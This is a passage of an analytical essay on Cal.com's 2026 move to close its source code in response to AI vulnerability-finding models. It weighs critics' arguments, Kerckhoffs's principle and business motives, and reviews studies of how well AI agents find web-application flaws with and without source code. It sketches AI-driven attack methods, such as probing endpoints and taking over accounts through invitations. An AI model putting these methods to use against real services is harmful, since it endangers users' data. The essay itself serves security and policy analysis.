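By May, however, Mythos was a larger part of Pumfleet's argument. On stage with Pennarun, he complained that a model existed that "may or may not be able to completely break my code base", and that without access he had no good way to defend against it. He had earlier argued that scanning could not prove the code safe, but now his objection was that the company could not run the best scanner.

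As long as Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, most attackers could not run it either. Pumfleet's deeper fear was that this would not last. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released models that anyone could download and run, and he asked what would happen when a Chinese developer did the same with an equivalent of Mythos. Nobody could then monitor its users or cut them off. He thought anyone with such a model might be able to hack into almost any system, including some of the most secure open source projects.

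Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale and writes the apenwarr blog, was more optimistic. He thought it mattered most who got Mythos first. Criminals would have used it to exploit important software before anyone could repair it, so he called Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start "a gift". He also doubted that better models would keep finding new flaws forever. He said that most software has never had any security review, and that AI tools can now check every change as programmers make it. He thought this would gradually make software harder to attack.

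His answer is strongest for the long term, but Pumfleet was mainly worried about the period before then. The head start also went to selected organizations, and Cal.com was not among them.

Pennarun expected the best security models to become extremely expensive. He said companies whose products everyone depends on would have to pay, while people with small programs for their own use should keep them off the public internet so that nobody could attack them. Cal.com cannot take the cheaper option, because a booking page is useful only if strangers can open it. It must either pay for protection on the scale of much larger companies or look for another way to make attacks harder.

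Asked about regulation, Pumfleet said governments might help even things out, as they do with rules that let everyone trade fairly on the stock market. He mentioned export controls and new laws as possibilities. Export controls might slow the spread of a powerful model, but they would do little once people had downloaded it.

### Advice to other projects

According to the blog rentierdigital, Richelsen said that any open source application was at risk and that its developers should make all of its code private, or at least the sensitive parts. Cal.com did something close to the latter by keeping a reduced version public as Cal.diy.

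This advice goes further than the founders' argument supports. Cal.com runs its program on its own servers, so most outsiders never receive a copy, and making the code private keeps new versions from them. It also holds other people's data and has few staff to protect it. A company in the same position has the same reasons to consider closing its code.

Much open source software is different, because people install it on their own machines. If its makers hid the source code, attackers could still get the finished program. Schneier on Security predicts that AI will soon be able to find vulnerabilities in that program without the source. By closing their code, those projects would lose the help of outside researchers in return for protection that may not last long.

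## The case for keeping the code open

Most of Cal.com's critics agreed with its founders that AI had made flaws easier to find, but disagreed about how a company should respond. Closing a repository stops honest outsiders from reading new code and reporting flaws in it. The existing flaws remain, and attackers can still reach the running service. If closing the code hinders attackers only a little and defenders a lot, more flaws will survive in the private version and customers will be less safe.

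### Fewer defenders

Sam Saffron, a co-founder of Discourse, made this argument most fully. More than 22,000 communities use Discourse's forum software, and its code has been public for 13 years. Discourse hosts software whose code anyone can read, as Cal.com did before its move, so Saffron was defending a risk his own company takes.

In his reply for Discourse, he pointed out that a web application sends much of itself to every visitor's browser, including the JavaScript that runs the pages, the format of the requests they send to the server, and many of the rules for checking what people type. Anyone could always read this material, and AI makes reading it much easier.

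The flaws that Gecko Security found in Cal.com in January suggest how far an attacker could get this way. If the site's own pages used the unprotected addresses for fetching bookings, an attacker could have found them in the browser. The account takeover would have been harder to spot because it depended on signup code that never leaves the server. Saffron conceded that closing the repository may hide "some server-side implementation detail", but Cal.com's worst known flaws were in its server-side code.

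He also wrote that AI can find flaws in compiled programs without the source. That matters for software people install, but users of a hosted service (SaaS) don't receive the server program. In the Hacker News thread on Cal.com's announcement, Terretta asked, "How do you decompile a SaaS?" Another commenter, thombles, agreed with Cal.com that a company can notice and block outside probing.

Saffron's second argument is stronger. Closing the code stops volunteers and independent researchers from scanning it, so only the company can, while attackers go on studying the service from outside. He called this "a reduction in defensive capacity" and said hundreds of outside developers had contributed security patches to Discourse.

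Cal.com's own history supports him, although its founders drew the opposite lesson. In the months before the announcement, jaydns, Gecko and Strix all reported flaws in the product, which gave the company the chance to fix them. The reports were alarming, but the flaws would have been there without them. Closing the code may not end such reports, but it will slow researchers who would have started from the code.

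The value of outside help also depends on its quality, which was changing quickly. In February, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, described a stream of poor AI-written reports alongside some real flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). A few weeks later, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman was more positive. He told Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who later covered Cal.com for ZDNET and The Register, that the reports had improved about a month earlier and that open source projects were now getting AI-made reports that were "good, and they're real" (quoted in Willison, April 3, 2026).

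Even good vulnerability reports take staff time. Discourse has paused its cash rewards for them because AI made flaws so easy to find that the company could no longer judge claims fairly. Cal.com is small and could have trouble keeping up with the reports outsiders send.

Saffron's third argument is that a team that expects strangers to examine its code will look for flaws earlier and harder, while a team with private code may feel safe because outsiders can't see it. Discourse's latest monthly release fixed 50 security issues that its own AI scans had found.

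The 50 flaws are good evidence of Discourse's effort, but weaker evidence that outside review works. At least some of them had probably been in public code for a long time without any volunteer reporting them. Discourse's staff found them with a commercial model, and could have done the same with private code.

In the Hacker News thread on Strix's post, people who had worked on closed source software said that most companies neglect security until an attack embarrasses them, and that clients resist paying for it. These are anecdotes, but the incentive they describe is plausible. Publishing the code makes neglect riskier for a company, which gives its engineers a better argument for spending money on security.

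### Attacking every change before release

Strix accepted more of Cal.com's premise than most critics did. It agreed that AI had transformed the search for vulnerabilities and that programmers now produce code faster than human specialists can review it. But it rejected Cal.com's conclusion because its own agents can work without source code. They send requests to a live service, control a browser, watch the traffic and look for ways around permission checks. A company that closes its code is therefore betting that its staff will find flaws faster than many outside agents.

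Strix proposed that companies use the same kind of agent on their own systems. The agent would try to exploit each code change as soon as a programmer proposed it, before the company released it. Changes to servers and networks would also trigger attacks.

If a Cal.com engineer had changed the signup page for invited users, the agent could have set up two organizations, created a user in one, and tried to register the same email address through an invitation from the other. If that replaced the existing user's password, as it did in the flaw Gecko found, the engineer would have learned of the problem before any customer was at risk.

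Strix sells this kind of testing and ends its post by inviting readers to try the product. It also publishes its framework as open source, so it had a second interest in defending open development. Several Hacker News commenters read the post as marketing.

The more serious objection is that Strix's proposal works just as well on private code, so it gives Cal.com no reason to keep the code public. Strix did give the company a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone. But in the main thread, vlapec wrote that a closed source company can use AI to secure its code without letting others use AI against it. Someone writing as Cal.com said in the Strix thread that the company already did this, with internal scanners, manual penetration tests and a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reports. The same person said Strix's tool had missed many flaws that other tools found.

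A defender of open source can answer that more scanners are better, especially if each finds different flaws, as Pumfleet said Cal.com's six scanners did. But attackers can add scanners too, and they need only one flaw that everyone else missed.

Another commenter, lexlambda, argued that defenders have an advantage because an attack often needs several flaws in a row, and fixing any one of them stops the attack. This advantage would not have applied to Cal.com's January login flaw, which took only a single request to exploit.

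### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many critics dismissed Cal.com's decision as security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. The objection goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

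He used "secrecy" to refer to the tables, code dictionaries and machines that correspondents used to apply the key. They would still have to protect the key itself. An army has to give this equipment to many officers, and any of them might lose a copy in battle. His third requirement was that people could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked, so the officers could agree on another if the enemy learned it. If their security depended on a secret dictionary, the capture of one copy would mean replacing everyone's.

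Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to replace its secret methods with one it could teach openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it. He also wanted officers to learn how to break ciphers, because otherwise they would keep making mistakes that exposed the key. He thought the army trusted weak ciphers because too few people had seriously studied codebreaking. He described a coded dispatch that reached the ministry on a Sunday, when the official responsible for codes was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the message within a few hours.

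Modern writers usually shorten Kerckhoffs' principle to the rule that only the key should be secret. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people often forget that the key must also be replaceable. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, combines the second and third requirements into a wider rule that any security system should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace.

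A web application's keys, in this sense, include users' passwords and the secret values a server uses to sign login sessions, all of which can be changed after a leak. The source code corresponds to Kerckhoffs's tables and machines, so a well-designed application should stay safe even if everyone can read the code.

An unknown bug does not fit this scheme. It is a kind of secret, but nobody chose it, and the company cannot replace it without first finding it. Nor can anyone calculate how safe that secret is. The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar point about secret algorithms in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research center. He wrote that we can work out the odds of guessing a random key, but not the odds that an adversary will guess which algorithm we use.

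A program as large as Cal.com almost certainly has unknown bugs, so it does not meet Kerckhoffs's standard whether its code is public or private. While the January login flaw was in the public code, customers were relying on attackers not to notice it.

Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on secrecy is good advice on how to design an application, but it doesn't settle whether a company should publish its code. Schneier made this distinction in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (2002). He thought publication worked so well in cryptography because many capable people are willing to examine published ciphers, and many others on the same side need to build such systems and can learn from the mistakes.

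Cal.com meets both conditions only in part. Researchers did examine its code, and AI has increased the number of people who can. Self-hosters and developers of other scheduling programs could also learn from its mistakes. But a good cipher may stay the same for years while experts study it, whereas Cal.com's code changed several times a day, and any change could make an earlier review out of date.

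### Obscurity as one layer

The CERIAS post is a useful check on the slogan because its author, who helped popularize it in the early 1990s, complained that people had taken it too far. Secrecy makes an attack harder, and an intruder who has to probe an unfamiliar system is easier to detect. Most systems already depend on obscurity, since a flaw does no harm while no attacker knows about it. But the post warns companies against relying mainly on secrecy, which offers little protection once the secret is out.

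MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, but calls it a significant risk as the primary means of protection. It advises designers to ask whether knowing the code would be enough to break the system, as it was with the January login flaw.

Cal.com can reasonably say it follows this advice. Its representative in the Strix thread described "the benefit of security through obscurity" as an addition to scanning and human testing. Critics who only quote Kerckhoffs are answering a stronger claim than the company made.

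Open-source advocates have a better reply, which is that a private repository hinders researchers as well as attackers, while a firewall makes attacks harder and still lets researchers read the code. Closing the code improves security only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. One commenter in the Strix thread argued that public code reduces the attention an attack takes, so openness helps security only if the community volunteers more attention than attackers devote to it.

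Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book on Unix security with the CERIAS post's author, commented that public code is safer only if people actually audit it, find the flaws and get them fixed. In the Hacker News thread on Discourse's post, one skeptic cited xz Utils, an open source compression tool in which somebody had planted a backdoor. Others replied that people had caught it partly because the project was open. Both sides have a point, since the project's openness gave the attacker a way in but also allowed others to notice the backdoor.

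### Sharing the cost of audits

A final argument for open source is that its users can share the cost of making it secure. Breunig (2026) made this argument in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. He started from tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked several models to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, at about $12,500 per attempt. The models were still making progress when they reached their spending limit.

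Breunig concluded that a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will. If so, a component that many companies use has an advantage, because those companies can share the cost of the search. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that this makes open source libraries more valuable.

If 1,000 companies use the same open source library, and each spends $500 scanning it and shares what it finds, the library gets $500,000 worth of scanning. A company that writes its own replacement would have to pay for the whole search itself. Breunig made this argument in response to programmers who wanted to use AI to write their own versions of small libraries after attackers had tampered with popular ones.

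His premise has held up so far. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley reports that by July, four publicly released models with private weights had also completed the 32-step attack, as had Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. But the test measured attacks on a simulated network, and it may not show how long searching one program's code keeps revealing new flaws. In the main Hacker News thread, jstummbillig argued that stable software should favor defenders, because they have to find each hole only once while attackers run out of holes to find. paisawalla replied that this works only if the software stops gaining features.

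Sharing has limits even for libraries. As Breunig acknowledged, attackers will spend more looking for flaws in popular packages because those flaws are worth more to them. Users may also leave others to pay for security. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, says that individuals long sacrificed their own time and health to keep open source secure. That is starting to change. One commenter quoted a March announcement of $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Another, skybrian, expected the scrutiny to go to a few popular libraries, with little for the average one.

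The argument fits Cal.com's own application less well. Companies that build a library into their products have a reason to scan it, since its flaws become theirs, but Cal.com's hosted customers pay the company to take care of the software. Some self-hosters and large customers might have paid for audits, but they are a much smaller group than the users of a popular library, and Cal.com would still have had to answer to everyone else after a breach.

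Cal.com benefits more from shared spending on the components it uses. Next.js, the framework its product is built on, had a maximum-severity flaw that Cal.com inherited. Thousands of other companies had the same reason to want it fixed, and Cal.com can still use their work if its own code is private.

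## The charge that security was a pretext

Many readers of the announcement doubted that Cal.com was closing its code for security. They thought the company wanted to do so for commercial reasons, and that AI gave it an excuse its users would find hard to dispute.

### Who made the charge

Sam Saffron made a mild version of the charge in Discourse's reply. He did not think Cal.com was acting in bad faith, but called the security argument "a convenient frame for decisions that are actually about something else". The founders could have sincerely believed their argument and still accepted it more readily because it suited them. Saffron listed the pressures that usually lead companies to close their code, but gave no evidence that any of them had influenced Cal.com. Sourav Rudra of It's FOSS only wondered whether AI was the catalyst or "the perfect scapegoat".

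Forum commenters were more blunt. On Slashdot, rsilvergun wrote that the company just wanted an excuse to close its software without a backlash. Others also saw an excuse but disagreed about the motive behind it. Local ID10T thought Cal.com was leaving open source because the product had become profitable, while bill_mcgonigle wrote that such moves usually follow the collapse of a business model. On Hacker News, ltbarcly3 posted a press release template for 2026, with the unpopular decision left blank and AI given as the reason.

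*Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse* (Sharma, 2026) also reports reactions from Reddit, where the self-hosting community's verdict was "another one bites the dust". One user thought the announcement was meant to frighten people into paying.

These discussions were fairly large. Sharma counted 263 points (votes from readers) and 190 comments on the main Hacker News thread within hours. The later thread on *Cal.diy* reached 259 points, and Slashdot's had 92 comments. In *Open Source Isn't Dead. Cal.com Just Learned the Wrong Lesson*, bearsyankees gave an early count of 64 points and 29 comments for the thread on Strix's post.

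The threads show that suspicion was common among people who follow open source, but they are weak evidence of what Cal.com's customers thought. Many comments were about other questions, such as whether secrecy works, and some people posted in more than one thread. No commenter claimed inside knowledge of the decision.

### Possible business motives

The critics proposed several motives, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

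One possible motive is fear of rivals. Saffron described how painful it is when a well-funded competitor copies a company's repository and sells a hosted version at half the price. FOSS Force found it refreshing that Cal.com had not made the usual complaint about others "stealing" its code, but Pumfleet had made that complaint about four years earlier, in a section of his essay on open source headed "Stealing". He wrote that some people ignored the AGPL, and that a competitor could copy Cal.com's features into a closed product without anyone finding out. He said the company could do little except build a strong brand and hope that its community would report the copies.

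Cal.com's worry about rivals taking its code was real, but the company had lived with it for years. Pumfleet did not name any rival that had done so, and a Hacker News commenter who blamed "too many decent clones" did not name any clones.

AI may have made copying a bigger threat. Sharma quoted a commenter who suspected that Cal.com feared someone would use AI to "copyright-wash" its product. One AI system could read the code and describe what the program does, and another could write a new program from the description. Copyright protects the code but not the functions it performs, so the copier could argue that the AGPL did not apply to the new version.

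Closing the repository only partly protects against copying, because a copier can also work from the running service. One Hacker News commenter thought an AI tool could clone Cal.com in a few evenings by exploring its website. Another replied, "Do it then". In the forum thread *What are your thoughts on cal.com changing to cal.diy?*, neon_nova was already building a personal booking system with AI and hoped to have it on a test server by the end of the day. A personal booking system is far easier to build than a replacement for a service that thousands of businesses depend on.

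Gormo, who had installed Cal.com for an employer, suggested that the company had a narrower fear, that self-hosters would use AI to avoid buying a license. The paid features were in the public repository, so self-hosters could ask an AI tool to unlock or rebuild them. Closing the source would help more against this, since outsiders would no longer see how new paid features worked. This explanation fits what Cal.com removed from the public code, but there is no evidence that many people were avoiding payment this way.

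Sharma blamed weak sales, saying that Cal.com "couldn't convert enough free users to paid ones", but gave no figures. Cal.com has not published how many of its free users become paying customers. Sacra's estimates of the company's annual revenue rose by about 60% between the end of 2025 and July 2026, which does not look like a collapse. The estimates can't show whether closing the code helped, because they span several months both before and after the announcement.

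Pumfleet had long known that free use was a problem for revenue. In his essay he compared WordPress, the open source program behind 455 million websites, with Webflow, a closed service with about 100,000. Investors valued WordPress's parent company at $7.5 billion and Webflow at $2.1 billion, or about $16 per WordPress site and $21,000 per Webflow site. The comparison is crude because the parent company owns other businesses, but it shows how much value an open source company can create without being paid for it.

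Cal.com's founders had themselves wanted to avoid paying for every user. Richelsen's hiring marketplace had over 5,000 users, and at the $19 per seat that Pumfleet cites, a commercial scheduler would have cost about $95,000 a month. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* argues that marketplaces and telehealth companies could run large numbers of bookings on Cal.com's free code, and that closing it pushes them towards paid contracts. It gives no figure for how many companies did this. Some may still not need to pay, because a marketplace that gives each person a separate booking page could build on Cal.diy.

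The company had also reserved features for paying customers well before 2026. A copy of its commercial folder, *Enterprise Edition* (2022), contains code from February 2022 for billing teams, but only on the hosted service. In the GitHub discussion *Self-hosted free license*, an exasperated user asked why there was no chart of what self-hosters could not do. The reply was that everything outside the commercial folder was under the AGPL, and that an explanation of the differences was taking longer than expected. Gormo recalled that later releases put previously open features, including team calendars, behind a paywall. That is one user's account, but it suggests the free version was shrinking before Cal.diy.

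Small teams had the most reason to feel pushed into paying. Sharma gives the standard price as $12 per user per month, or $864 a year for a team of six. A self-hoster in the forum thread said it was $15, about as much as they paid for Zoom. The self-hoster had hoped Cal.diy would include team features for free, but Cal.com "just removed it from the project instead".

Saffron thought investors might also ask why a company was giving away what they had paid for. Cal.com's investors had put in $32.4 million by April 2022, and the valuation they accepted that month was still about 24 times the company's estimated annual revenue at the end of 2025. They had good reason to want faster growth. But no investor has commented publicly on the decision, and no dispute with the founders has been reported. The same investors had backed the company when its code was open.

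Saffron also suggested that running a community is exhausting, because users object to decisions, file complaints and threaten to start their own versions, and that closing the code makes this stop. Cal.com had a lot of this work, as the backlog it left to Cal.diy's maintainers shows. But Pumfleet writes warmly in his essay about outside contributors, who fixed bugs, translated the program and often became employees. In Vancouver, Avery Pennarun described maintainers facing a hundred AI-written patches they had no time to read, according to the transcript published by apenwarr, but Pumfleet did not give this as a reason for closing Cal.com.

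### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Critics saw Cal.com as the latest company to use open source to grow and then restrict it. The usual examples are Elastic (which makes the search engine Elasticsearch), HashiCorp (the infrastructure tool Terraform), and Redis (the database of the same name).

| Company | Change | Main reason given | Independent version | Return to open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
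| Elastic | January 2021: from a permissive license to source-available terms | Amazon sold a competing service under the product's name | OpenSearch | August 2024, with the AGPL as an option |
| HashiCorp | August 2023: source-available terms for future releases | Other vendors profited from the code without contributing enough | OpenTofu | None by February 2025, when IBM completed its purchase of the company |
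| Redis | March 2024: from a permissive license to source-available terms | Cloud companies sold the database without paying Redis enough | Valkey | May 2025, with the AGPL as an option |
| Cal.com | April 2026: from the AGPL to private code | AI made public code a danger to customer data | None with a visible following by early December 2026 | None, but the company hopes to return |

Sharma wrote that the earlier companies "at least had the decency" to say they needed money. Those companies did discuss their commercial interests openly, but they mostly presented their changes as a defense against unfair competitors. Cal.com is unusual in giving customer safety as its only reason.

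Cal.com also chose a different remedy from the other three companies, which kept their code readable but stopped competitors from selling it as a service without permission. Cal.com hid its production code and let competitors sell services based on the part it left public. If it had mainly wanted to stop rivals from hosting its product, it could have used a source-available license like the others. Attackers could still have read the code under such a license.

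Cal.com also had less to gain against such rivals. Elastic and Redis had started with licenses that let cloud companies keep their improvements private, and both later chose the AGPL when they returned to open source. Cal.com already used the AGPL and kept its most valuable features under commercial terms. No company was known to be selling Cal.com's program on a large scale, as Amazon had done with Elastic's and Redis's software.

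Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community* notes that the three earlier changes protected sales but drove some users to independent versions or other products. It adds that Cal.com will have to find more of its customers through its own marketing and sales staff, because engineers can no longer try the full program on their employer's systems before asking the purchasing department to pay for more.

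### Evidence that the security reason was sincere

Pumfleet denied a second motive. Slashdot quoted him as saying the decision was "entirely around the vulnerability that open source introduces". Someone writing as Cal.com on Hacker News added that closing the code hurt the business more than it helped. The company would be expected to say this whether or not it was true, but it is plausible that the move hurt the business. A commenter, lrvick, said two companies would cancel their subscriptions because they had chosen Cal.com only for being open source.

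The most useful outside account comes from Strix, which strongly opposed the decision. After several weeks of reporting flaws to Cal.com's engineers, Strix wrote that the move came from "a deep desire to keep their community safe". It had no need to defend a decision it opposed, although it had reason to stay on good terms with a company it was working with. Because Strix dealt with the engineers, it was better placed to judge how seriously they took security than what the founders had discussed with investors.

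The MIT license on Cal.diy also counts against some of the alleged motives. A company afraid of cheap copies would not normally make its basic product easier to copy. The license is weaker evidence against a wish to protect paid features, because Cal.com removed those first. Williams calls the removed parts "commercial features". The engineers chose what to remove according to what the company sold, which included harmless features such as analytics as well as sensitive ones such as company logins.

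A commenter in the Cal.diy thread, franga2000, took this as proof that security was not the reason. But Cal.com had rewritten the login and data-handling code in its production version, so the public edition no longer showed attackers exactly how those parts worked. Security explains why Cal.com made its production code private. The company could still use its price list to decide what to give away, and commercial interest better explains why Cal.diy has no team features.

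Some critics found the timing suspicious. One thought a company could not have abandoned a core principle so soon after Mythos was announced, but Cal.com had probably started preparing before then. Sharma pointed to a guest post by Hex Security's founder on Cal.com's blog the day before the company announced its move to closed source. The post does look like part of a planned campaign, but a company with a sincere reason would also want to prepare its readers.

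Pumfleet probably exaggerated how much the founders were giving up. In the announcement he called open source "a core principle we built this company around", and in Vancouver he said the company had always been "huge like open source evangelists". Yet in his earlier essay he wrote that neither founder was a die-hard fan of open source, and he advised others to publish their code only if it solved a problem for their product. Openness had been a useful way for Cal.com to build and sell the program, so the founders could drop it without a hidden motive when the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits.

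The critics also separate business from security more sharply than a company can. Cal.com sells mainly to large organizations, which would be likely to leave after a serious breach, so protecting customers' data also protected revenue. Its engineers' time is expensive too. In Vancouver the moderator asked Pumfleet whether customers had pushed for the change. He described a risk assessment and a duty to protect customers, but did not say that they had pushed for it.

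There is good evidence that Cal.com had a real security problem, and no evidence that its founders privately gave another reason. The commercial benefits may still have made the decision easier. Without internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have closed its code if doing so had threatened its main source of income.

### What Cal.com owed its contributors

Contributors have a complaint even if security was the real motive. Sharma counts 947 of them, and some of their work is probably now in a private product. A commenter on Discourse's forum called the decision an insult to everybody who had helped the product grow.

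The critics' legal claim is weak. The AGPL did not oblige Cal.com to publish its future work, since a copyright owner is not bound by the conditions it sets for others. People who signed a contributor agreement had also agreed that the company could release their work on other terms.

Anyone who contributed AGPL code without signing would have a stronger claim. Cal.com would have to get that person's permission to use the code in a closed product, or replace it. This would not apply to the earliest contributions, which were made under the MIT license, because it already allowed closed use. No contributor appears to have publicly made such a claim.

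One Slashdot commenter explained that the arrangement still felt unfair because contributors usually see the AGPL as a promise that nobody can take their work private. When combined with a contributor agreement, the license stops everybody except the company from doing so. If a volunteer and Cal.com each wrote half of a feature, only Cal.com could put the whole feature into a closed product. Cal.diy's MIT license lets both do this, so its terms are more equal than the old ones, but the change came too late to give contributors equal rights in the private product.

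What Cal.com morally owed its contributors depends on how one sees the exchange. If signing the agreement settled the matter, contributors got what they had agreed to. They could use the program for free, and the company hired many of them. Cal.com's own staff had also written most of the code. A Hacker News commenter, evanelias, asked whether the company had ever promised to keep everything open forever, and saw no reason to expect it to pay for endless security scans if it had not.

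Others see contributing as an exchange of favors that no contract fully describes. Pumfleet's essay gives the example of a business that writes a Microsoft Exchange connection for its own use and offers it to Cal.com. The business gives its work away but can reasonably expect to benefit from later improvements to the program. Cal.com encouraged this expectation by calling itself open source and describing its code as a public good. Saffron wrote that a company can't take five years of contributions, "close the gate", and claim to be grateful.

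On the first view, Cal.com's motive makes no difference, because the contributors had already consented. On the second, a real danger to customers could justify breaking an unwritten promise, but a wish for higher sales could not. Even if the danger was real, the company should have looked for a way to protect customers that took less from contributors.

On Hacker News, hayleox suggested publishing the code after a delay. HashiCorp's license already works in a similar way, with each release becoming open source after four years. Contributors would eventually have received the improvements built on their work, and attackers would have had to wait to read the newest code. Pumfleet did not discuss this option in the announcement.

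## How much source code helps an AI attacker

Cal.com's decision rests on the premise that an AI agent is much more dangerous with the source code than without it. Researchers tested this in 2026 by running the same agents on the same web applications with and without the code. In the two most informative studies, agents with the code found roughly one and a half times as many flaws. That advantage is much smaller than the five to ten times that Pumfleet cited.

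### How an agent searches with and without the code

An agent that has the source code can start with the files most likely to be faulty, as Carlini and colleagues had Mythos do. It might find, for example, that the code for fetching bookings looks up a booking by its number without checking who is asking. It can then run a private copy of the program, create two users and have one request the other's booking. If the program returns the booking, the flaw is real. If not, the agent can add lines to the program that print what happens at each step, and look for the reason.

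Without the source code, an agent starts much as a customer would, by opening an account and trying each feature. It records the requests the browser sends and the replies, and uses them to list the addresses the service answers and the information each one expects. Then it changes one detail at a time, such as an identifier, and compares the replies. To test the same suspicion about bookings, it would use one test account to request a booking that belongs to another.

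A flaw like this can be almost as easy to find from outside once the agent has the right address, but finding the address is often the hard part. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that includes realistic web applications, most agents did much better when the testers told them which addresses were vulnerable.

*RECEIPT* (2026) suggests how much an outside search can miss. In tests on 50 open source web applications, the standard scanner ZAP got no further than start, login and status pages in 19 of them, and two other outside scanners got no further in 24 and 28. An agent that read the source reached working pages in all 50. But ZAP and one of the other two scanners do not use a language model, so the comparison is better evidence of the limits of older scanners than of what a modern agent gains from the code.

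Cal.com gives an outside agent more to start from than many applications do. Anyone can open an account, the code that runs in the browser contains many of the server addresses, and the company offers an API.

### Hex Security's two figures

The estimate of five to ten times came from Hex Security, but its founder, Ahmad, wrote in a guest post on Cal.com's blog that access to source code raised detection by only about 20% on the XBOW validation suite.

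XBOW, a company that makes AI agents for penetration testing, has a suite of 104 small web applications. Each has a planted flaw and a hidden piece of text that an agent can get only by exploiting the flaw. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) counts 26 categories of flaw in the suite. According to *Mako* (2026), XBOW rates only eight of the applications as hard, and the most common flaw is cross-site scripting.

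Suppose an agent finds 60 of 100 flaws without the source. A 20% rise could mean that it finds 72 with the source, or 80 if Ahmad meant percentage points. The number of flaws found can rise fivefold only if the agent starts at 20 or fewer, so for this agent the fivefold figure could only refer to cost or time. If a search costs $500 without the source and $100 with it, the flaw is five times cheaper to find, even if both searches find it in the end. Ahmad's post has no comparison of cost or time.

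Even the 20% gain is not possible for every agent. pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis*, from the makers of another testing agent, lists self-reported scores from various projects. XBOW's own agent solved 85% of the suite, and an agent called KinoSec solved 96 of the 104 applications without the source. A 20% gain, whether relative or in percentage points, would put both above 100%. To gain 20%, Hex's agent must have started at 83% or lower.

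The best-known agent that reads the source, Shannon, solved 100 of the 104, only four more than KinoSec. According to its documentation, Shannon ran on a cleaned version of the suite without hints, so the scores are not directly comparable. The suite has also become too easy to show a large benefit from source code, because an agent that already solves nine-tenths of it can improve only slightly.

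Ahmad added that Hex sees the same gap in real systems, but the post's field data do not measure it. Hex reported 829 critical or high-severity findings at 28 companies, or 44.6% of all findings. That implies a total of about 1,860, somewhat fewer than the "~2000" in the post. At the stated average of 21.6 findings per scan, that total implies about 86 scans, or about three per company. Nearly two-thirds of the scans found at least one critical flaw. The most common type, with 177 findings, let an attacker reach other users' data by changing an identifier.

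The post does not separate companies with public code from those with private code, or give the number of scans in which the agents had the source code. Repeated scans may also have counted the same flaw more than once. The data support Ahmad's claim that agents find many serious flaws in production software, but they can't show whether publishing the code made those flaws easier to find.

### Tests on real web applications

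The best evidence on software like Cal.com's comes from a Johns Hopkins University paper. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 132 real logic flaws in open source software, all published between January 2025 and March 2026. Cal.com's serious flaws in January were of the same general kind. One of the 132, in the log-management program Graylog, let an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator's account.

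The researchers ran each vulnerable program in isolation and gave each of six AI agents one attempt at it with the source code and one without. The agents could use the running application in both attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. A hidden monitor checked whether the agent had achieved the forbidden effect, so mistaken reports of success did not count. The researchers also removed product names and similar clues to stop agents from recalling published flaws.

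| Model | Found without source (of 132) | Found with source (of 132) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 28 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 33 | 2.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 18 | 28 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| All six, successful attempts | 88 of 792 | 143 of 792 | 1.6 |

Every model found more flaws with the source code. Only the weakest, MiniMax M2.5, found five times as many, and it had found just two without the source. The strongest, Opus 4.8, found about a third more.

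Between them, the agents found 63 of the flaws. They found 36 both with and without the source code, 22 (about a third) only with it, and 5 only without it. Some of the difference between the two settings is probably luck, since each agent had one attempt per setting. When the researchers repeated a selection of attempts, five that had succeeded the first time failed.

More time did not make the source code more useful. The researchers took ten flaws that none of the six agents had found, added two newer OpenAI models, and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Five attempts succeeded without the source and three with it. One of the added models, GPT-6 Astra, refused every task, so the study can't show what the strongest current models gain from source code.

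Agents also failed to use code they had read. Kimi K2.6 noticed in the source of n8n, an automation program, that the function for stopping a job did not check whose job it was, but it never confirmed the flaw by trying to stop another user's job. The most common reason for failure, in 35% of unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent did not work out which rule the program was supposed to enforce. An agent that can see what the code allows may still have to guess what the developers meant to forbid.

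The study probably understates how often agents find something useful to an attacker, because it scored only one chosen flaw in each program. Without the source code for Gitea, which hosts code repositories, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but missed the chosen flaw. Opus 4.8, also without the source, found that flaw, which let someone with read-only access to a project get a release the owner had not yet published.

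Real attackers also know which product they are attacking. When the researchers restored the product names for 20 of the flaws, successful attempts rose from 51 to 98 out of 240, a larger gain than access to the source code gave in the main test. Part of the gain came from recalling flaws that were already public, which would not help an attacker find a new one. Some also came from information about how the product works, which attackers could still use against Cal.com because it cannot hide its name.

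### Small programs and vendors' tests

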